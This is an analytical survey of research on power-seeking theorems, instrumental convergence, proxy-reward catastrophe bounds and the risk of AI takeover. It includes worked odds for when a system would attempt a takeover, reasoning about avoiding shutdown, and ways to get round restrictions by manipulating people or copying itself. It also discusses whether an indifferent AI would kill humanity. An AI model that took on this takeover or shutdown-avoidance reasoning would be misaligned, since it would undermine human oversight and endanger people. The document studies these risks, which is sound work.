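*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It covers any decision procedure with a setting that someone could change, such as the reward function that developers use in training. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if any setting that makes it favour A can be rearranged to make it favour B instead. If each such setting has *n* of these rearrangements, and they never overlap, then settings that favour B outnumber settings that favour A by at least *n* to one. The earlier theorem guaranteed only that at least as many settings favour B as favour A.

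Suppose that a Pac-Man player can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and that these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders, and one of the fruits has it in the other four. A utility maximiser therefore survives in two thirds of cases, which is *n*/(*n* + 1) with *n* = 2. A procedure that always chooses death isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

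Turner and Tadepalli use the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge to connect this to capability. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the game's first room under any of the reward functions they consider. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms could get a key in the first room, but would have to leave to get a sword. If the key were worth more, it might stay, and swapping the two rewards would make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. In 2022, they thought that agents trained by reinforcement learning were safe in this respect because they couldn't learn the complicated behaviour needed to resist shutdown, not because their goals gave them no reason to resist.

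The result depends on what the random rewards attach to. The player in Montezuma's Revenge has five actions. Suppose only climbing down the ladder avoids immediate death. If the rewards attach to the actions themselves, the agent climbs down only one time in five, so it usually dies. If they attach to what happens later, most reward functions favour climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli consider a system with random rewards for actions less worrying, but also less useful. The same problem arose with random utilities over whole histories, which made every sequence of button presses equally likely.

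Developers don't choose reward functions at random, even if a training process is retargetable. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but suspect that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

### Random desires without a bias towards power

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses ordinary decision theory instead of MDPs to study which choices an agent with random desires is more likely to make. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, keep the agent's desires as they are, or allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

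He starts from a symmetry. If the value of each possible world is independent and equally likely to fall above or below the same average, then a random agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts whose probabilities of leading to each world are fixed. This is consistent with the 99% figure for staying on, because staying on is the start of 99 different plans rather than a single act with fixed consequences, and the system can carry out whichever plan it likes best. The shutdown example is therefore a case of the bias towards having more choices later.

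The bias against chance appears once there are at least three options. Suppose two acts each lead to a known world, and a third spreads its probability evenly over a vast number of worlds. The third act's expected value is almost exactly average, because good and bad worlds cancel out. It is the best option only if both known worlds are below average, which has probability 1/4. Each of the other two acts is best with probability 3/8.

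These biases can conflict. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow said that an early action which allows more choices later is also less predictable, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a commenter's case. It matters whether the agent is what Gallow calls resolute, meaning it picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, or sophisticated, meaning it decides again at each stage. The conflict doesn't arise in the shutdown example, because the system knows its own goal and what each end state is worth, but in the real world, taking control might leave a great deal to chance.

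Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Bostrom's thesis also depends on some account of what it means to promote a goal, and *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the existing accounts don't support the dangerous version of the thesis.

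### When one option gives more power than another

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis that Gallow doubts, but he argues that earlier theorems depend too much on particular environments. In one of these, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, as Tarsney describes it, an agent allocates resources among the regions of its world, and specific rules determine how each region changes and how resources produce more resources. A theorem with such specific assumptions gives limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

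Tarsney's own model has a finite set of outcomes and an agent that maximises expected utility. The agent's utility function is random in the sense that no outcome is special, no range of utilities is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. He doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. An agent's position is more powerful if it offers a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the outcomes.

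If one position offers every lottery that a second position offers, plus some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position lets the agent adjust the second position's lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, because it can always improve on the second position's best lottery by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

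With some idealisation, staying alive never reduces the range of lotteries available to an agent, because a living agent can get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information never reduces the range either, because the agent can ignore it. The argument applies less clearly to money and computing power, which would have to help with every goal. Gallow objects that some definitions of power make it trivially useful. Tarsney accepts that these results are elementary, but replies that they also show a random agent may be willing to give something up or take a risk to gain power.

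Real choices usually involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, and then the ranking can fail. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which ones random agents will prefer. His example works with three or more outcomes. With ten, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, while the other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest.

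An agent that is easy to please, with utility 0 for one outcome and 1 for all others, prefers ruling out the bad outcome, which gives an expected utility of 1, to boosting a good one, which gives 11/12. An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for all others, prefers boosting the good outcome, which gives 1/4, to ruling out a bad one, which gives 1/9. Both goals are random in the sense that any outcome could be the special one. Predicting the choice requires knowing which kind of goal is more common, which can't be determined by counting options.

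Tarsney thinks the thesis is most predictive for agents that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. For any utility maximiser, no position is better than absolute power, and near-absolute power is almost as good. In a world with many rivals, where trying to gain power is risky and means giving up other things, the thesis may predict very little.

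### What a system would risk

Tarsney leaves open how likely a random agent is to seek power when it might fail and failure would be costly. Extending the end-state example gives one answer. Suppose that people already allow a system to choose among *m* end states. If it tries to seize control, it succeeds with probability *p* and can then choose among *N* more. If it fails, it gets reward 0, the worst possible. Rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Trying is worthwhile if *p* times the best of the *N* new rewards exceeds the best of the *m* rewards it could have had safely, which has probability

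$$P(\text{trying is optimal})=p^{m}\,\frac{N}{N+m}.$$

With *N* = 990, the results are:

| End states available without a fight | Certain to succeed | 90% chance of success | 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (only shutdown) | 99.9% | 89.9% | 49.9% |
| 9 | 99.1% | 38.4% | 0.2% |
| 99 | 90.9% | 0.003% | almost 0 |

A system usually tries to take power if it is sure to win, whatever people already allow it to do, but almost never tries if it could easily lose and has several acceptable options. The middle row is the most interesting for policy because it suggests that giving a system a few more things it can safely do might greatly reduce its reason to fight.

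That conclusion depends on uniform rewards, which usually give the system a high reward in at least one of the end states people allow. The best of nine uniform rewards averages 0.9. If the goal instead gives reward 1 to a single random end state and 0 to all others, the system has nothing to lose when people don't allow that state, so it attempts a takeover however small its chance of success. With nine allowed end states, this happens 99.1% of the time. If a takeover attempt has a 50% chance of success, the probability that the system makes one is therefore 0.2% with uniform rewards and 99.1% with a single rewarded state, though neither way of drawing goals favours any particular end state.

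### From more options to disempowerment

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this literature shows at most that power would help an agent achieve its goals. It doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad calls this last claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and says the argument for existential risk depends on it. He gives the example of a person who could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the rule of law.

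The comparison works better for trained systems than for random goals. Most people have scruples because of how they developed, whereas a random goal is as likely to reward harming people as to reward protecting them. Tarsney similarly argues that an aversion to power could stop a particular agent from seeking it, but if we know nothing about the agent's preferences, an attraction to power is just as likely.

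Thorstad also denies that the usual examples of faulty training show a fault large enough to be dangerous. A system that values green tea slightly too highly, for instance, is misaligned but poses no threat. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is evidence that a badly worded request needn't produce a harmful plan, but it is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do if it had the means to carry one out.

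Thorstad objects to the theorems themselves on the grounds that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering people. He reads the shutdown result as an answer to a later question, whether people could stop a system that was already trying to take over. His objection is partly right. A system might avoid shutdown by copying itself to another computer or by persuading its operators to leave it on, and neither would require control over all of humanity. But the result does give a motive for some conflict, because even a system with no other reason to oppose people would have a reason to remove their ability to switch it off.

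In one of his objections, he adds a place called Dreamland to the environment, a huge network of states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. By the logic of the theorems, most reward functions favour going there. If there are 99 end states outside Dreamland and 9,900 inside, a patient agent with independent rewards goes there 99% of the time. So either developers can make random agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, in which case we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either.

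The second answer is more plausible, but it doesn't refute the shutdown result. If a goal gives every state in Dreamland the same reward, those states count as one, and the system again prefers the outside world with probability 99/100. This assumes that the goal distinguishes between the 99 states outside. The MDP can't justify that assumption, because it specifies which states lead to which, but not which differences between states affect the reward. As with the draw over 1,000 states, justifying the assumption requires knowing where the goal came from.

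Thorstad makes a related objection about rearranging rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers, but that doesn't mean he came close to being a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of bad options doesn't bring him any closer. This seems right about anyone whose values come from a process that favours some values over others. The objection doesn't affect the theorems for a goal that really is random, but it means they can't show that a trained system is likely to have such a goal.

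Even if everyone accepted that goals are drawn at random, the argument would still have a gap, because gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all give way if anyone asked for different toppings. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive once agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when, or whether, power-seeking policies tend to disempower others. According to Thorstad, Gallow suggests that disempowering people might even reduce a system's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

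Different goals need not lead to serious conflict. Suppose two systems have independent uniform rewards over the same 1,000 end states. They share a favourite only one time in a thousand, but the end state with the highest combined reward gives each of them about 0.98 on average, against 0.999 for its own favourite. Both should therefore prefer a compromise to even a modest risk of losing everything. People are much harder to satisfy in the earlier example, where only one of the 1,000 states is good for them. A system with random rewards values that state at 0.5 on average, so it would have to give up about half of what it could get to leave people a good future.

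Whether a system would lose anything by trying to take power depends on whether people could resist it effectively, and none of these theorems models people who defend themselves. Carlsmith treats success against human opposition as a separate condition in his informal argument. Using the theorems to make a prediction would require estimating how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much the system could have had without one.

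## How much a capable system with an unrelated goal would destroy

The power-seeking theorems cover what a system with a random goal would try to do, but not how bad the result would be if it succeeded. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) address this question in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* by comparing a system that knows nothing with one that understands the world but knows nothing about what people want. They argue that the ignorant system is useless but safe, while the competent one is catastrophic.

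One illustration is a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network with random weights controls its joints, the robot falls over and stays there. It would need training to do anything else, good or bad. But if the robot were superintelligent and another random network turned its camera images into a reward, it would do everything in its power to get the images that score highest. A world that produces those images may look nothing like the present one.

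### Contemporary and primordial value

Marklund and colleagues define two reference points for this comparison. *Contemporary value* is the best expected result of any policy chosen without information about the environment or human preferences. It is roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys the system. *Primordial value* is the best expected result of competently pursuing a reward function that carries no information about human preferences or the environment.

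The paper scores outcomes between −1 and 1. Nearly all outcomes are expected to score close to 0, because few arrangements of the world contain anything people want. If so, primordial value is also close to 0. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between primordial and contemporary value.

Much worse results are possible. In the 1,000-state example, if the good state scores 1, the torment state −1 and each of the 998 empty states 0, a system with random rewards scores 0 on average, while a system that deliberately worked against people would score −1. If the present world scores 0.5, a system that can't do anything leaves it there.

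The gap between 0.5 and 0 is an assumption, both in this example and in the paper. Marklund and colleagues support it with cases like the robot, but they don't prove that random goals lead to worthless outcomes. Assuming the gap exists, they prove how much a designer would have to convey about human preferences to keep a fully capable system above the threshold.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

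In this model, people's true preferences are a reward function *r*\* over outcomes. The designer can't write *r*\* down exactly, so the system gets a proxy *r̂*. It then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The mutual information *I*(*r*\*; *r̂*) measures, in bits, how much information the proxy contains about the true preferences. A *k*-bit message from the designer can convey at most *k* bits of this information.

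Theorem 1 gives a lower bound for any proxy that keeps the expected result at or above the safety threshold *V*<sup>†</sup>:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\mathrm{att}}}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline V+\overline\sigma/2)\right).$$

Here *V̄* is the primordial value, and *σ̄* is the standard deviation of the true reward that results from pursuing the uninformed reward function. The attainability *p*<sub>att</sub> is the chance that a capable system could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome has the best chance. Bern(*a*) is a coin that lands heads with probability *a*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two such coins are:

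$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathrm{Bern}(a)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(b))=a\log_2\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

A simple case, similar to one Marklund and colleagues use to explain the proof, shows where the bound comes from. Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, and that every outcome belongs to one of a million groups. Circumstances the designer can't foresee will make one group possible and rule out the others. The proxy therefore has to point to a safe outcome in group after group, because any of them might turn out to be the possible one.

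Picking out something that occurs once in a thousand takes about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the system only has to end up safe half the time, the average falls to about five bits per group, and being free to choose which half lowers it to about four. For a million groups, the total is about four million bits.

The formula gives the same answer. With a threshold of 0.5, an attainability of one in a million and a last term (*V̄* + *σ̄*/2) of 0.001, the divergence is 3.98 bits and the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, roughly the size of a novel in plain text. If the last term is 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup> instead, the divergence rises to about 500,000 bits and the bound to over 60 gigabytes.

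| Last term (*V̄* + *σ̄*/2) | Attainability 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500 bytes | 0.5 megabytes | 500 megabytes |
| 2<sup>−1,000</sup> | 62 kilobytes | 62 megabytes | 62 gigabytes |
| 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup> | 62 megabytes | 62 gigabytes | 62 terabytes |

Marklund and colleagues describe the amount of information needed as prohibitive, but the table shows that this depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. If the information came only from people choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice would provide at most one bit. Half a megabyte would then take at least four million choices, which is expensive but not prohibitive, while 62 gigabytes would take at least 500 billion.

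Their example with very large numbers is a coding agent that maintains a company's software. An outcome is the complete record of future prompts, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would need a contingency plan that lists perhaps millions or billions of records.

The figure in terabytes seems to overstate how much information is needed to pick out a safe outcome. The bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description of one is. If a thousandth of all possible records were safe, ten bits would be enough to pick out a safe one, however many terabytes it filled. Picking one out would take terabytes only if a large share of the record's details had to be right. That may be true of the code, where one wrong character can break the program, but most lines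 in a log could be different without harming anyone.

### Goals that treat similar outcomes alike

Theorem 1 assumes, as before, that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the reward of a flourishing world is unrelated to the reward of the same world with one pebble moved. This makes the designer's job much harder than it would be in reality, because nothing the system learns about one outcome helps it judge another.

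Theorem 2 weakens the assumption by dividing the outcomes into cells that the system knows about. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and the rewards for different cells are independent. The bound keeps its form, except that the system now only has to reach some outcome in a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps the designer, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If one outcome in a cell is out of reach, the others probably are too.

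The size of the bound depends heavily on that argument. If each outcome in a cell instead had its own independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a cell with a million outcomes would contain at least one attainable outcome 63% of the time, and the bound would fall from four million bits to about six bits. The real case is presumably somewhere between these two. An earthquake might rule out every future in which a particular power station keeps running, but there are many other ways to supply electricity, and most people wouldn't care which one the system used.

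Both theorems also assume that whether the system can reach a result is unrelated to whether people like it. This is doubtful, because people have spent centuries making the things they like attainable.

Marklund and colleagues also assume that the system breaks ties between equally rewarded outcomes by going down a fixed list of outcomes, not a list of policies. Even a system whose objective gives every outcome the same reward therefore steers the world competently to some arbitrary outcome. Without this assumption, such a system might perform like a random policy, which is safe. That would contradict the theorem, because the objective takes no bits to specify.

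This is mathematically harmless and makes no difference to a goal with a single favourite outcome, but it leaves out goals that are easy to satisfy. A system whose goal is met by one paperclip, whatever else happens, could leave the world almost unchanged.

### Goals that are partly right

Real objectives carry some information about what people want, even if too little. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents an early model of what goes wrong with such objectives. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, all competing for limited resources, but the system's objective includes only some of them.

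One example is a service that recommends content. People care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective, because the other two are harder to measure.

Suppose the service starts with 7 units each of diversity and well-being and 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, the two things it measures, the total rises at first and reaches 20 when all four amounts are 5. The system continues until it has about 7.07 units each of revenue and engagement quality and no diversity or well-being. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

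This loss is mild because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that pursuing any incomplete objective eventually causes unlimited loss if two conditions hold. The omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough, and resources must be too limited to keep people's total utility above a fixed level while some attribute goes to an extreme.

An objective can include everything people value and still lead to a bad outcome if it makes different trade-offs than they would. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives of this kind. If the recommendation system's objective included all four attributes but gave revenue 1,000 times the weight of each of the others, the system would end with almost 10 units of revenue and 0.01 of everything else. The total would be about 10, which is worse than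 if it had ignored two attributes completely.

A system that agrees with people about most outcomes can still cause a disaster. In another of their examples, a system controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. It agrees with people about three of them but gives its highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. For continuous worlds, Cross and colleagues prove that a disastrous objective exists no matter how little disagreement is permitted. They construct it by adding a very thin spike of value at the outcome people like least. A powerful optimiser would eventually find the spike, even though a test that samples outcomes at random would almost certainly miss it.

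They note that these results show only that such objectives exist. Estimating how likely such an objective is would require a probability distribution over goals, which their model doesn't have. They consider weighting objectives by simplicity, but the weights would depend on the choice of programming language, as the weights for random goals did.

### When the objective can change

As a remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that designers keep updating the objective. In the recommendation example, the designers could switch to diversity and well-being once the total stopped rising. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to a system whose objective is updated this way, because the theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the system learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues say that a system should be able to do better if the designer can correct it as it acts, or if it can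 ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn what people want by observing the world.

Updating a system's goal helps only while the designer can still do it. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) that continual feedback can itself become a target. A system that learns from human approval for as long as it runs is in effect maximising long-term approval, and there may be ways to get approval that people wouldn't approve of if they understood them.

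Theorem 1 also covers only objectives that score outcomes, which Marklund and colleagues call consequentialist. It doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating what a person would do. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. However, a system whose parameters are frozen after training isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it. It might still behave as if it were, and the researchers leave the conditions under which a frozen system is safe to future work.

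### Stopping before the peak becomes a cliff

In the recommendation example, people would have done best if the system had stopped halfway. Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, generalises this. It concerns a system that starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and moves only part of the way towards maximising its proxy. The probability that it follows policy *π* is

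$$\hat P_\lambda(\pi)=\frac{P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'}P_0(\pi')\,e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi')}},$$

where *P*<sub>0</sub> is the starting distribution, *f̂*(*π*) is the policy's expected proxy reward and *λ* is the optimisation pressure. At *λ* = 0, the system acts at random. As *λ* grows, it puts nearly all its probability on the starting policies that score highest.

According to the theorem, however few bits the designer can send, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive pressure *λ* for which the system does better than contemporary value. The only condition is that some starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. The proof uses a proxy that combines a weak copy of the true reward with a lot of random noise. The noise is as likely to favour a bad policy as a good one, so when the pressure is very low, its effects cancel out and the effect of the weak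 copy remains.

An invented example shows the benefit and its limits. Just under half of the starting policies have a true value of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1, and just under half have a true value of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0. One in a million exploits a flaw in the proxy and has a true value of 0 but a proxy reward of 2.

| Optimisation pressure (*λ*) | Chance of exploiting the flaw | Expected true value |
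|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.57 |
| 13 | 47% | 0.32 |
| 15 | 87% | 0.08 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.00 |

The proxy reward rises throughout the table, so a designer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. Even a designer who tracked the true value would get little warning, because it is still well above its starting point at a pressure of 10 and has almost disappeared at 15. Theorem 3 guarantees that a good level of pressure exists, but it doesn't help the designer find it.

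Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways. They penalise a language model for moving too far from the version they started with, or they end training early. Gao and colleagues have measured how much worse GPT-3 language models do when a proxy is optimised too far. However, limiting optimisation also limits what the system can do for people.

### Measuring the loss against the present

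"Catastrophic" has so far meant falling below a threshold that depends on what a competent system with an uninformed reward would achieve. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) used a definition of this kind in an early version of their other paper, but they say in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that they became dissatisfied with it. It relied on facts about the environment that aren't obvious, because applying it requires working out what a system with an unrelated goal would do.

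The new definition uses different reference points. *Baseline value* is the value of the future if nobody deploys the system. It is usually close to contemporary value, but the two can differ. A system with no information that pressed buttons at random in a chemical plant might still do far more damage than leaving the plant to its staff.

*Orthogonal value* is the value of a future unrelated to human preferences. Formally, it is the expected value of a sequence of states that is statistically independent of those preferences and drawn from the probability distribution with the shortest description. Primordial value instead involves a system competently pursuing an uninformed goal, so the two are equal only if that pursuit happens to produce futures worth as much as the unrelated one.

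The definition then measures a loss as a share of the drop from baseline value *V*<sup>∅</sup> to orthogonal value *V*<sup>⊥</sup>. A result *V* is *η*-catastrophic if

$$V\le V^{\emptyset}-\eta\,(V^{\emptyset}-V^{\perp}),$$

where *η* is between 0 and 1. A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than the baseline, so its *η* is close to 0. At *η* = 1, the system has undone everything that made the world better for people than an arbitrary one. (Cross and colleagues also use the term "*η*-catastrophic", but their *η* is a level of human value, not a share of a loss.)

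Marklund and colleagues calculate both reference values for a small artificial world, a 48 by 48 grid whose edges wrap around. One random cell is the best place for the world to be and another is the worst, and their effects fade with distance. By the time anyone considers deploying a system, human activity has brought the world near the best cell. If nobody deploys it, the world has an 80% chance of moving one cell closer at each time step until it gets there. A reward counts 0.9 times as much for each time step it is delayed.

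Staying at the starting cell forever would be worth about 4.1 on average, and continued human progress adds about 3.7, so the baseline value is about 7.8. A future unrelated to human preferences is as likely to be near the worst cell as near the best one, so the orthogonal value is 0. A system that left people with 7 would destroy about 10% of the 7.8 they had to lose, and one that left them with 3.9 would destroy half.

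The grid also shows why orthogonal value isn't a prediction. A system with a random favourite cell would start near the best cell and collect some reward while moving away from it, so its expected result would be above 0. How far above depends on how fast it could move and how much people care about the near future.

### A city in Minecraft

Marklund and colleagues illustrate catastrophe with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks, because a position on a grid would not ordinarily count as a catastrophe. A designer has spent a long time building a city and is considering whether to deploy an AI system to help. The designer has an ideal city in mind, but some cities would be worse than no city at all. In their example, the designer has a phobia of spiders, and the worst city is one in which every building looks like a giant spider.

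The game world in the example has a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. Choosing every block at random is so simple that a Python program can specify the distribution in 12 symbols, not counting the standard opening and closing. The resulting world would be noise, with no parks or houses. A particular arrangement of ten blocks would appear somewhere in it with a probability of about 4 in 10<sup>18</sup>, and a house needs far more than ten blocks.

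Other distributions are just as simple, including one that produces a world made entirely of air. Marklund and colleagues argue that a program of 12 symbols or fewer is unlikely to produce anything the designer would want, because 12 symbols aren't enough to describe a building or a park. They aren't enough to describe a spider-shaped building either. A future unrelated to the designer's preferences is therefore terrible compared with the city but far better than the worst case.

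This argument is informal and depends on the programming language. One could construct a language in which the shortest program produces the designer's ideal city. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological, which seems reasonable, but they admit they don't know whether there is a deeper reason why states that are simple in ordinary languages are rarely desirable.

Whether an AI system with a random goal would turn the city into noise depends on how the goal is drawn. If every state of the game gets an independent random reward, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. A system that could rearrange every block would then produce the same noise as picking a state uniformly at random, and primordial and orthogonal value would be roughly the same.

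Other indifferent goals would lead to less destruction. A system whose only goal was to stand on the highest hill would have no reason to touch the city. A system whose goal was to build the tallest possible tower might pull the city down to use its blocks. For goals like these, the loss depends on whether the things people value are useful to the system or in its way, a question the idea of instrumental convergence was meant to answer.

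### Pursuing any goal to the extreme

Kovarik and colleagues call the strongest general claim about such losses the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The extinction-level version is that almost any goal people might specify would kill everyone if a system pursued it far enough. They call it weak because it concerns only unlimited optimisation, which may never be achievable. They take no position on whether it is true.

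They set out a representative argument for it with four premises.

1. People can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" or "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. A badly specified goal gives a system reason to disrupt its environment, since it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Taken to the extreme, this disruption would kill everyone, because people need their bodies and their environment to survive. The system might also kill them in advance to stop them from interfering.
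4. Restrictions on what the system may do won't hold against a powerful enough system.

The example for the fourth premise is a hypothetical robot whose owners have drawn a chalk circle around it and told it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build another robot without that instruction, or erase the chalk. It could also do something its owners hadn't thought of.

The premises are not equally well supported. The first is widely accepted, and the results on partly right goals show how an imperfect specification can lead to serious losses. The second fails for goals that are easy to satisfy, such as making a single paperclip, unless the system keeps using resources to become more certain that it has succeeded. The third moves from lost value to lost lives, which needs a separate argument about how much the system would have to give up for people to survive.

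Kovarik and colleagues mainly ask what a formal model would need in order to test the argument, and they derive a condition from each premise. The things people care about can't be basic elements of the model, as they would be if the system had two buttons labelled "help" and "harm". The system must be able to take almost anything apart. Some outcomes must represent human extinction. The system must also have at least one way around restrictions, such as influencing other agents or copying itself.

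By these standards, the results on lost value provide little information about extinction. Theorem 1 assigns each outcome a number for how much people like it, but doesn't model the people themselves. The best cell of the grid is hardly more informative than a button labelled "help". Minecraft is much more informative, because a city there is made of blocks that a player can break. But Kovarik and colleagues use a model of Earth built in Minecraft as their example of an environment that meets every condition except the one about getting around restrictions. The human player in the city example might allow that condition to be met, if the AI system could manipulate the player, but the argument about simple distributions doesn't cover this possibility.

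A model that met all the conditions might be too complicated to prove anything about, and an experiment with a sufficiently powerful system could cause the disaster it was meant to study. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to establish whether AI could cause extinction. They don't rule out dividing the problem into parts that simpler models can handle, and the work on lost value could address one of those parts.

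The clearest omission is opposition to the system. In the grid and Minecraft examples, people improve the world when nobody deploys the system, but neither example covers people defending what they have built. Theorem 1 doesn't represent rival AI systems separately, although they could make some outcomes unattainable. The calculated losses are therefore most relevant to a system that nobody can stop. If the designer noticed the AI system taking a park apart and could still switch it off, the loss would be the part of the city it had already dismantled, minus whatever the designer could rebuild.

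## Whether an indifferent system would kill everyone

A future can lose nearly all of its value even if people survive in a small part of it, so the losses calculated above don't determine whether anyone would survive. Suppose a system already holds all power and its goal gives no weight to people. Whether they live depends on how much sparing them would set back that goal, and on whether the system has any reason to accept the setback.

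### Soares's argument

Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a truly indifferent system would destroy all life that began on Earth. One reason is that living things contain energy. Soares recalls, without rechecking, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. With more energy, the system could launch its space probes sooner and reach some galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

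Soares argues that the system could gain from harvesting the biosphere even though there is far more energy elsewhere, because it can harvest the Sun as well. It gains as long as the biosphere holds more energy than it takes to collect. The gain would be very small, though. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so by Soares's figure the Sun gives off as much energy in under half a millisecond as the whole biosphere holds.

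People could also die without the system using their bodies for anything. If it surrounded the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze.

Soares's next reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another. The first system could try to watch everyone and stop each attempt while people tried to evade it, but he thinks killing them would be easier.

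He also considers whether people could survive by being useful, as cows do. People keep cows partly because they can't yet turn the matter in a cow into something they want more. A sufficiently capable system could turn the matter in a human into a better worker or trading partner. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and most that remain are alive because some people enjoy having them around.

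The argument doesn't apply to a system that enjoyed having people around, which Soares agrees would keep them. He thinks that making a system care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as giving it the right goal, but he says he isn't defending that claim in the post.

### The price of sparing people

In a comment on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing people would gain a system between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources available to it. Nearly all of that gain would come from avoiding delay. Industry growing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, which Christiano considers a more important danger than a Dyson sphere, and keeping Earth liveable might slow the growth by about a month. He considers the energy in the biosphere negligible compared with that delay.

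Ryan Greenblatt arrives at similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay a system's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. This might mean that people lived in shelters while the oceans boiled. Leaving Earth intact would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. Uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, might take a trillionth.

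The system would lose far more resources to the delay than to supporting people afterward. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt suggests that the system could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause to move people into them, and then resume building. Giving humanity a star after a few decades would take far less than one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of a patient system's resources.

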